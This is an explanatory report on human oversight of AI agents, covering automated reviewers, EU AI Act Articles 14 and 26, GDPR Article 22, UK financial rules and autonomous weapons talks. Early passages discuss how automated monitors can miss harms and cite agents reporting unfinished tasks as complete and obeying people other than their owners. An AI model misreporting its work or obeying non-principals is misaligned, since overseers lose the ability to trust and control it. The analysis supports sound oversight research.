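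Kiener's reply is persuasive when the type of harm is as predictable as a leak. It becomes weaker as the type is described more broadly, because almost anything an agent does belongs to some "type of harm" that its user could have taken precautions against, if only by not using it. Baum and colleagues limit the duty to harms that the user's role requires her to guard against, which helps when roles are clear. They leave compensation as a separate question. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents, and they do not extend it to agents that an institution runs or several people supervise jointly.

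### Can this kind of control be an illusion?

No set of rules can cover every case. Under Rule 3, the agent declines interviews with journalists outside the contact list. Suppose an old collaborator, now writing for a newspaper, requests an interview from her new work address. The agent should probably agree, but an exception for former collaborators would need its own exceptions. Baum and colleagues accept that the rules will be incomplete. They want the agenda to state reasons that other reasons can outweigh, such as protecting research time, and they want hard cases to go to the user.

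This reply assumes that the agent can recognise a hard case. Baum and colleagues themselves cite work by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models handled tidy ethical examples well but struggled to separate what mattered from irrelevant detail. Escalation conditions that ordinary software can check, such as a second refusal, are therefore more dependable than an instruction to ask about anything unusual, but they cover far fewer situations.

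Automated reviewers make mistakes too, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may miss the same things. A second AI added to check the first would itself need checking. People can instead check the reviewer's overall performance rather than each decision. They can plant known harmful actions, measure how many the reviewer misses, and sample the actions it allowed. This takes far less human time than approving every action, but somebody must have the authority to withdraw a reviewer that fails. The results also apply only to the kinds of harm the testers thought to plant.

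An organisation could also produce impressive agendas, inspection schedules and revision records without changing what its agents do. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They argue that their requirements make it easier to recognise, but concede that the requirements cannot prevent it. Their use of tracking suggests that changing a rule and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes with it is a better test than reading the paperwork. They also acknowledge that a user without enough time or support will fail at the work of oversight even if the software is sound.

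Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated the advances in alignment that some people expect to make such oversight unnecessary. They add that flexible agents will always serve users whose needs conflict, so some failures are unavoidable.

In the experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues and Anthropic tested parts of this approach, namely plan-based supervision and automated checks. The full cycle of agenda, action and inspection is still a philosophical proposal, and nobody has compared it with other ways of supervising an agent over months of ordinary work. The four design properties and Calvert's framework guide designers but don't measure how much harm they prevent.

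Baum and colleagues doubt that present systems meet their three requirements. They cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues, who catalogued 11 kinds of failure in deployed agents, including obeying people who were not their owners and reporting unfinished tasks as complete. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents until systems can meet the requirements. The group leader could still let an agent arrange her meetings, as long as she gives it no access to the confidential manuscripts.

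## What does the law require of the human overseer?

Baum and colleagues' advice to postpone high-risk uses of agents is not legally binding. The EU's AI Act does regulate such uses, but it would barely affect the secretary agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The list covers recruitment but not answering a professor's email.

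Suppose a company sells an agent that shortlists job applicants, and the group leader's university uses it to fill a research post. The company is the provider, the university is the deployer, and a personnel officer supervises the agent.

### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 deals with the design of the system, so its duties fall mainly on the provider. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The purpose of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

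Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build a measure into the system, specify it for the deployer to carry out, or combine the two. The recruitment company might program its agent to hold every rejection for a day, and instruct customers to read a sample before the rejections go out.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

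| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the personnel officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the agent handles foreign degrees badly, and can see if it stops shortlisting people who hold them |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust a ranking too readily |
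| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 means a strong candidate or only a close match to the advertisement |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | She can stop the agent before it sends more rejections |

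Clause (b) probably achieves the least, since wrong advice misled even physicians who had taken a course on AI.

Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities. This is the only paragraph that requires approval before action. For most high-risk systems, a human on the loop could be enough. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) therefore gives a common but inaccurate summary when it describes the Act as requiring a human in the loop.

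### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The university's duties come from Article 26:

- Paragraph 1: use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- Paragraph 2: assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Paragraph 3: this leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources.
- Paragraph 4: make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
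- Paragraph 5: monitor the system as the instructions describe. If there is reason to think that using it may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.
- Paragraph 6: keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a serious gap in the Act. The provider must specify oversight measures, but in their reading the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. If the provider tells the university to read a sample of rejections, the university might argue that appointing a trained officer is enough.

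That reading is disputable. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, and paragraph 1 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. Paragraph 3 also refers to the deployer's freedom in implementing the provider's measures, which makes little sense if implementation is optional. A court could reasonably find that the university has to read the sample. Until one does, a cautious provider would build important measures into the software.

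McClune complains that nobody says who the overseer is. The Act specifies which organisation must appoint her and what qualities she needs, but not how senior she must be or how many cases she may handle. An employer could appoint a junior employee with only nominal authority and give her 400 applications to check by Friday. The words "authority" and "support" should rule this out, but to check compliance, a regulator would need to look at her workload and at what happened when she last overruled the system.

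### When the duties apply, and how anyone checks them

None of these duties apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

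For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own system before selling it. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows the EU's technical standards. In May, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reported that these standards were still unfinished and said they should explain how a provider of autonomous agents can satisfy Article 14. National authorities can investigate later, and most breaches of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

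*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed process rules encourage box-ticking. An inspector can confirm that the university appointed and trained an officer and kept its logs, without judging whether any of this made the system safer. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many bad rankings the officer catches.

### Decisions about people

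An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the rejected applicants. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have a legal effect or affect them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a loan or a job can. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

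Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate the decision, the person affected can demand human intervention afterwards, give her own view and contest the result.

Organisations therefore have a reason to add a nominal reviewer. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They said that the reviewer's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who clicks through the agent's list without opening the applications would not meet this standard.

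The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency scored how likely a woman was to repay, and a lender then refused her a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Having a human make the final decision does not change this if the score in effect determines the outcome.

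An agent makes it harder to tell which step is the decision. Suppose the recruitment agent reads 200 applications and gives the officer the ten it ranks highest. She studies all ten carefully and picks three for interview. No human considered the other 190 applicants, so on a natural reading of Article 22, the agent alone rejected them.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with a looser rule and a more explicit test. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Organisations may generally take such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

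The 2025 Act does not specify how much time, information or expertise makes human involvement meaningful, though ministers can add detail through regulations. Reed and colleagues noted in July 2026 that the AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, still dealt only with systems that predate generative AI.

Under both laws, authorities mostly check compliance after a complaint or during an investigation. The organisation has to show that it complied, so the university would need some record of what its officer considered, and a log of 200 clicks would be poor evidence of that.

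### Named managers in finance

UK financial regulators focus less on the reviewer than on the manager responsible for the system. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior managers in banks, insurers and investment firms have defined areas of responsibility. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. She does not have to review any of the AI's decisions, but she must be able to show that somebody had the system under control.

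The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026), which contains 20 short case studies. The document creates no new requirements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026), and firms must decide what is proportionate for each use of AI.

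The FCA's publication warns that adding a human reviewer does not automatically reduce risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's summary. Manual checks can falsely reassure a firm while faults in its model or management remain. Senior managers must understand the risks well enough to oversee them, but the FCA doesn't expect them to become technical specialists. It also wants firms to decide who is accountable and how problems will be escalated before they deploy agents, and to keep an inventory of the agents they use.

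National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that deployed AI tools before setting up governance. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the FCA considers one-off approval insufficient for AI agents and wants continuous assurance.

Other financial officials have similar doubts. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. Participants from banks and insurers had told the Bank in late 2025 that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more testing, monitoring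 and limits on outcomes (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). These firms had an interest in saying this because they would have to pay for the reviewers, but their view agrees with the evidence on approval fatigue.

Naming a manager meets part of the tracing condition, because she knows that others will hold her to account. The condition also requires her to understand what the system can do, and firms look weaker on this. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October. It found that 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms for the most important systems they bought from outside suppliers. These firms may also have run their own tests, but the FCA criticised firms that accepted such assurances without challenge.

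The same survey suggests that the regime has hardly been tested on highly autonomous agents. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

The regime also depends on what counts as a "reasonable step". Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. A manager whose agent makes an unforeseen trade cannot tell from 20 illustrative cases whether her precautions were enough. The FCA's flexibility lets firms replace a useless approval step with something better, but the manager finds out only afterwards whether the regulator considers her steps reasonable.

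### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that these rules may do harm if people cannot do what they require. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require the human input to be "meaningful".

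Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the required oversight. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to its human reviewer instead of asking whether it should use the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

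He proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and present empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

His first claim has held up well in the experiments on radiologists and Anthropic's testers, though people do improve results in some tasks. The claim about legitimacy is harder to establish, because a survey of what policies require cannot show that agencies would have rejected the same algorithms without an oversight rule. Agencies might have bought the algorithms anyway and used them without a human reviewer.

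A defender of the AI Act can also reply that Article 14 is only one of its safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check their data for bias and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a reviewer is not expected to make up for a bad system. Human review also has value beyond catching errors. A rejected applicant benefits from being able to explain a gap in her career to someone with the power to reconsider, even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the agent on average.

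This reply works better for the right to contest a decision, where a person reviews one case on request, than for routine supervision, which exists only to catch errors. Green's demand for evidence beforehand would strengthen Article 14 without replacing it. For example, the recruitment company could plant unsuitable rankings in a trial and report how many the customers' officers noticed.

### Do the rules fit agents?

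Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. An overseer has to follow the system's actions in real time, but an agent may act too fast or pass work to other agents. Automatic shutdown requires somebody to specify the dangerous events in advance, which is difficult if the agent works in unfamiliar situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to. If the recruitment agent has already emailed 190 rejections, the officer can stop it at once but cannot undo the emails the applicants have read.

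The provider may also lack the information it needs. It must explain the agent's limits to the university, but it probably built the agent on another company's model. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's disclosure rules for model developers too general to support close oversight of agents. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists loss of control as a risk but gives little concrete guidance on preventing it.

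*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents and calls the conflict between required human control and autonomous systems a "human oversight paradox". "Paradox" is too strong a word for the AI Act, because Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action and says that oversight measures should match the system's autonomy. A one-day hold on rejections, a limit on how many the agent may send and an automatic alert when it rejects an unusual share of foreign graduates could all count as such measures. These forms of anticipatory oversight and automated review make clause (e) much easier to satisfy.

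Where no such measure works, the problem may lie with the agent rather than the law. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, so if nobody can do this for a certain agent, its provider may not sell it for that use. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the Act's drafters did not have such agents in mind, but a rule that keeps these agents out of recruitment until they improve may still serve its purpose.

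The dependence on intended purpose is a more serious problem, because a general-purpose agent can move from a low-risk use to a high-risk one within an afternoon. Suppose the provider sells the group leader's secretary agent for handling email, and she tells it to shortlist the applicants as well. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That one instruction may make the university responsible for designing oversight into software it did not write. A careful university would block such uses in the agent's settings, because few of its staff will know this rule.

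### What the agent does unprompted

Reed and colleagues ask how far regulation holds an organisation responsible for what its AI does without being told to. They say the organisation has "goal autonomy" because it sets the aim, and the agent has "solution autonomy" because it chooses the means. For example, a bank might tell its agent to reduce missed loan payments, and the agent might send threatening messages to customers who are struggling to pay.

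Under data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for the outcome, and choosing to use an agent is part of that decision. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully, because no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence.

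UK regulators take the same position on agents. Legal 500 reports that the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office and two other regulators said jointly on 30 October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. This resembles an employer's responsibility for its staff, but Reed and colleagues think the comparison is limited because an agent is less predictable than an employee and cannot reliably explain why it acted.

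In practice, the strict rule is applied less strictly. Regulators issue guidance, and an organisation that followed it can often expect an order to fix the problem rather than a heavy penalty. Good governance can reduce risk but not eliminate it, so severe punishment for one isolated failure is hard to justify. Reed and colleagues conclude that the real standard is close to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls short of a guarantee. Article 26 of the AI Act is similar, since most of its duties concern precautions. Reed and colleagues treat the duty to suspend a risky system as the one absolute duty.

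That standard still requires more than a procedure for reviewing the agent's decisions afterwards. Reed and colleagues argue that the organisation must use technical means to keep the agent's actions within the range it expects. The bank would have to limit which messages its agent can send, rather than rely on an employee to read them the following week.

The law may also discourage organisations from monitoring closely. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence that an organisation knew about a problem, while minimal monitoring lets it plausibly claim ignorance. The bank's log of threatening messages could be used as evidence against it. The Information Commissioner's Office partly offsets this by considering self-reporting and strong accountability arrangements when it decides how to respond. But unless the bank expects the regulator to find out about the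 problem anyway, it would still do better not to keep the log.

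## How much human control must a weapon have, and who decides?

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes. Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. The treaty's members have been discussing for 13 years how much control the law should require, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years.

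An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, whether or not it uses AI, so a drone whose pilot chooses every target doesn't count. Once someone activates the weapon, its sensors search for anything that matches a target description. The person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

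### What the law already requires of an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, makes three main demands on anyone who plans or carries out an attack:

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
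- Precautions: take feasible steps to protect civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be civilian.

Suppose an army has taken over the buses on a country road to carry soldiers to the front. At noon, a commander on the other side sends a small armed drone to patrol the road for six hours and strike any bus it finds. She has good evidence that no civilians are travelling there. At two o'clock the army hands the buses back and passengers start to board. At three the drone recognises a bus and destroys it. This example extends one in the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law. In the ICRC's version, a bus carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before a strike.

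The buses were lawful targets only while they carried soldiers, but they looked the same to the drone at noon and at three. The commander's assessment of proportionality was also out of date, because a strike would now kill passengers and stop no troops. A pilot who saw families boarding would have had to call off the attack, but no one was watching to do so.

The commander may not have broken the law, because it judges her by what she could reasonably have known. A court might accept that she could not have predicted that the buses would return, or it might find that she should have expected some change within six hours. Humanitarian law sets no maximum time between a human decision and the resulting strike.

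### Judgement at noon, control at three

The US government prefers a different standard from the campaigners'. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it need not involve manual control. The directive also requires realistic testing and training. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

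The bus patrol could meet this standard. The commander understood the drone, weighed the evidence and chose the road and the hours. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or to stop or request further instructions. The drone was still within both limits at three o'clock.

The patrol would probably not count as being under meaningful human control. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), calls the user's working understanding of a weapon a key component of such control, and the commander had that understanding. But she couldn't foresee what a bus would be carrying three hours later, and she couldn't recall the drone if the enemy had jammed the radio link. She could have kept more control by limiting the patrol to 20 minutes or having the drone land when it lost contact.

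She can exercise full judgement at noon, but she has control only if what happens at three still depends on her. People applying the two standards can still reach the same verdict, because neither standard has a fixed meaning. An American military lawyer could decide that a six-hour patrol of a public road lacked an appropriate level of judgement. Someone who agrees with Mark Roorda that a proper targeting procedure keeps commanders in control could approve the patrol under the campaigners' standard.

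### A draft with both words in it

Members of the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block any decision. At the 2021 review conference, opposition from Russia, the United States and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (News, 2021).

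In 2023, members asked the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) described this as a long-winded way of saying that the group would keep gathering ideas.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), combined the rival standards into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations had already argued over what that phrase meant in September 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records. But the draft also listed practical measures. States should:

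- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it deactivates or destroys itself;
- restrict it to military objects within a defined perimeter.

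A separate provision prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The commander did limit her drone's time and area, so the question would be whether six hours was short enough. The draft gave no figures, and a single figure would be hard to choose because six hours may be far too long over a public road but reasonable over empty sea.

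The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are much less likely to become civilian between launch and strike. A bus is a military objective only because of how it is used, so under this restriction the commander could not have sent the drone. The July 2026 draft no longer includes the restriction.

### What the experts agreed, and what they left out

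The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, without a paragraph from the December draft that had required states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the final week, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph because it is treaty language, while In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He therefore deleted the paragraph and left the matter for possible future negotiations.

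By the last day, the phrase on the human role had become "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that these words created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon throughout its use. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records governments' views of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week. Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. The United States welcomed the paragraphs on control and judgement as a critical advance. France said the experts still had to work out several matters, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters and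 how accountability would work in practice. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The November 2026 review conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to limit killing without human control. Their proposal failed, and members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The experts will develop the accord and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

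The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russian procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Although it is at war, Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

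As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though general humanitarian law still applies to them. Under the two-year mandate, members have agreed to develop an instrument, which they had not done in 2021, but they have not agreed that it will be binding.

The UN General Assembly has moved faster because it votes by majority and its resolutions do not bind states. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

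Fewer states support more specific commitments. About 100 wanted binding rules at the November conference. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that the number ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW treaty's 128 members among them. That would be a large coalition for a separate treaty, but it is far from consensus.

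### Would a treaty help?

The ICRC's strongest argument is against autonomous weapons that target people. Humanitarian law protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and it prohibits giving "no quarter", or refusing to spare them. A target description that fits an armed soldier may also fit one who is trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, and it wants to prohibit them altogether. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them.

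Supporters add that existing law leaves too much room for interpretation. Austria warned that separate national approaches could undermine the law, and two careful lawyers could easily disagree about the bus patrol. Many supporters also see the matter as urgent. Campaigners say that armed drones that can strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though they are not yet widely used.

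Russia's main reply is that humanitarian law already applies in full, so it sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. A weapon that recognises a military radar more accurately than a tired pilot might indeed spare civilians. That argument supports some autonomous weapons, but it does not address the ICRC's worry about surrendering soldiers. Many treaty supporters would also regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them all.

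The American position is more about form and timing. In 2021, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the US delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it said would help clarify what the law requires. In September 2026, the United States wanted more time for detailed legal and technical work. India also asked for more time and warned against stigmatising new technology.

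Autonomous weapons are difficult to define. The experts defined them by what they can do and rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. This prevents a manufacturer from escaping the rules by describing its product differently, but it could also cover a drone that can attack by itself but that its users always fly by hand. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The bus patrol is an example of the second, since the drone may strike any bus. A weapon sent after three buses that the commander picked out herself might be an example of the first.

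Verification is even harder, because the same drone may wait for approval in one software setting and attack without it in another, and an inspector who examines it afterwards may be unable to tell which setting its crew used. A news article notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. This difficulty weakens any treaty that regulates use, although the CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. A ban on developing weapons to target people would at least give investigators designs, tests and sales documents to look for.

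If states cannot agree within the CCW, willing ones could write their own treaty, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for that, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Diplomats objected in 2021 that a ban agreed this way would achieve little if the countries making the weapons stayed out. Campaigners reply that the landmine ban put pressure on countries that had not signed. That precedent weakened in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty. South Africa wants negotiations but opposes moving them outside the CCW because rival forums could deepen the divisions.

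The content of the rules matters at least as much as their legal form. A binding treaty that required only "control and human judgment" would leave the bus patrol as debatable as it is now. If a non-binding text restricted such drones to attacking tanks, warships and radars, the commander's lawyer would know that the patrol broke the rules, though her government could still ignore them.

### Who would enforce it?

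Russia, the United States and Austria could all accept a text on human control because each could keep its own interpretation of it. Agreement on the principle has some value, since a government that endorsed it would find it harder to defend a weapon that nobody controls. But the CCW has no authority that could make the wording more precise for weapons, whereas technical standards, investigations and court rulings can clarify the vague wording of the AI Act's Article 14.

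The December draft left most of this work to the states. Each would review the legality of its own weapons, train its own operators and investigate its own incidents, and sharing information about the reviews would be voluntary. Courts can prosecute war crimes, but usually long after the event, and only if they have jurisdiction and enough evidence. If the commander's own army concluded that the bus patrol was lawful, other governments could object, but no international inspector would have the right to see the drone's log.

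## Which authorities oversee AI, and why is there no single one?

Civilian AI, unlike autonomous weapons, has many inspectors, but each covers only part of the field. A university using the recruitment agent from the earlier example would deal with a data protection authority over applicants' personal details and often with a different authority over discrimination. The table lists some of the main authorities as of December 2026.

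| Authority | Remit | Legal powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Unfair or deceptive practices in most industries | Investigate, sue, obtain binding orders | Usually cannot fine a company for a first offence; most banks are outside its remit |
| Food and Drug Administration (US) | Medical devices, including some diagnostic software | Review products before sale, order recalls | No power over software that is not a medical device |
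| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (US) | Vehicle safety | Demand crash reports, order recalls | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (US) | Testing of advanced models | None | Developers can refuse access |
| State attorneys general (US) | State AI and consumer laws | Sue for penalties | Congress can override state laws |
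| AI Office (EU) | General-purpose models and some systems built on them | Demand information, test models, require fixes or withdrawal; the Commission can fine | Most other AI systems are outside its remit |
| National market surveillance authorities (EU) | Most other AI systems | Inspect documents, order correction or withdrawal, fine | The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Personal data in any field | Inspect, give orders, fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | No power where an AI system uses no personal data |
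| Financial Conduct Authority (UK) | Financial firms and markets | Authorise firms, fine them, ban individuals | Limited to financial services |
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (UK) | Coordination of four regulators | None | Cannot give its members instructions |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Online services, including public AI services | Require assessment and registration, order suspension | Shares AI policy with several ministries |

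### US federal agencies

The United States has no general federal AI law. Its agencies apply statutes that Congress wrote for particular products or practices. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, may have no authority over a chatbot that gives general health advice, because the chatbot may not count as a medical device.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the widest reach. If a company advertised that a person checks every decision its AI agent makes, and nobody did, the FTC could sue it for deception. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and the company pays a fine only if it breaks the order.

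None of these agencies decides whether a general-purpose model is safe enough to release. The closest thing to a federal authority on that question is a testing centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The government founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal bodies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

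NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's work as helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). It cannot require a developer to submit a model, fine the developer or delay the model's release.

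In June, Trump added a second voluntary scheme through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The scheme explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The scheme would not cover a model that was dangerous for reasons other than its hacking ability.

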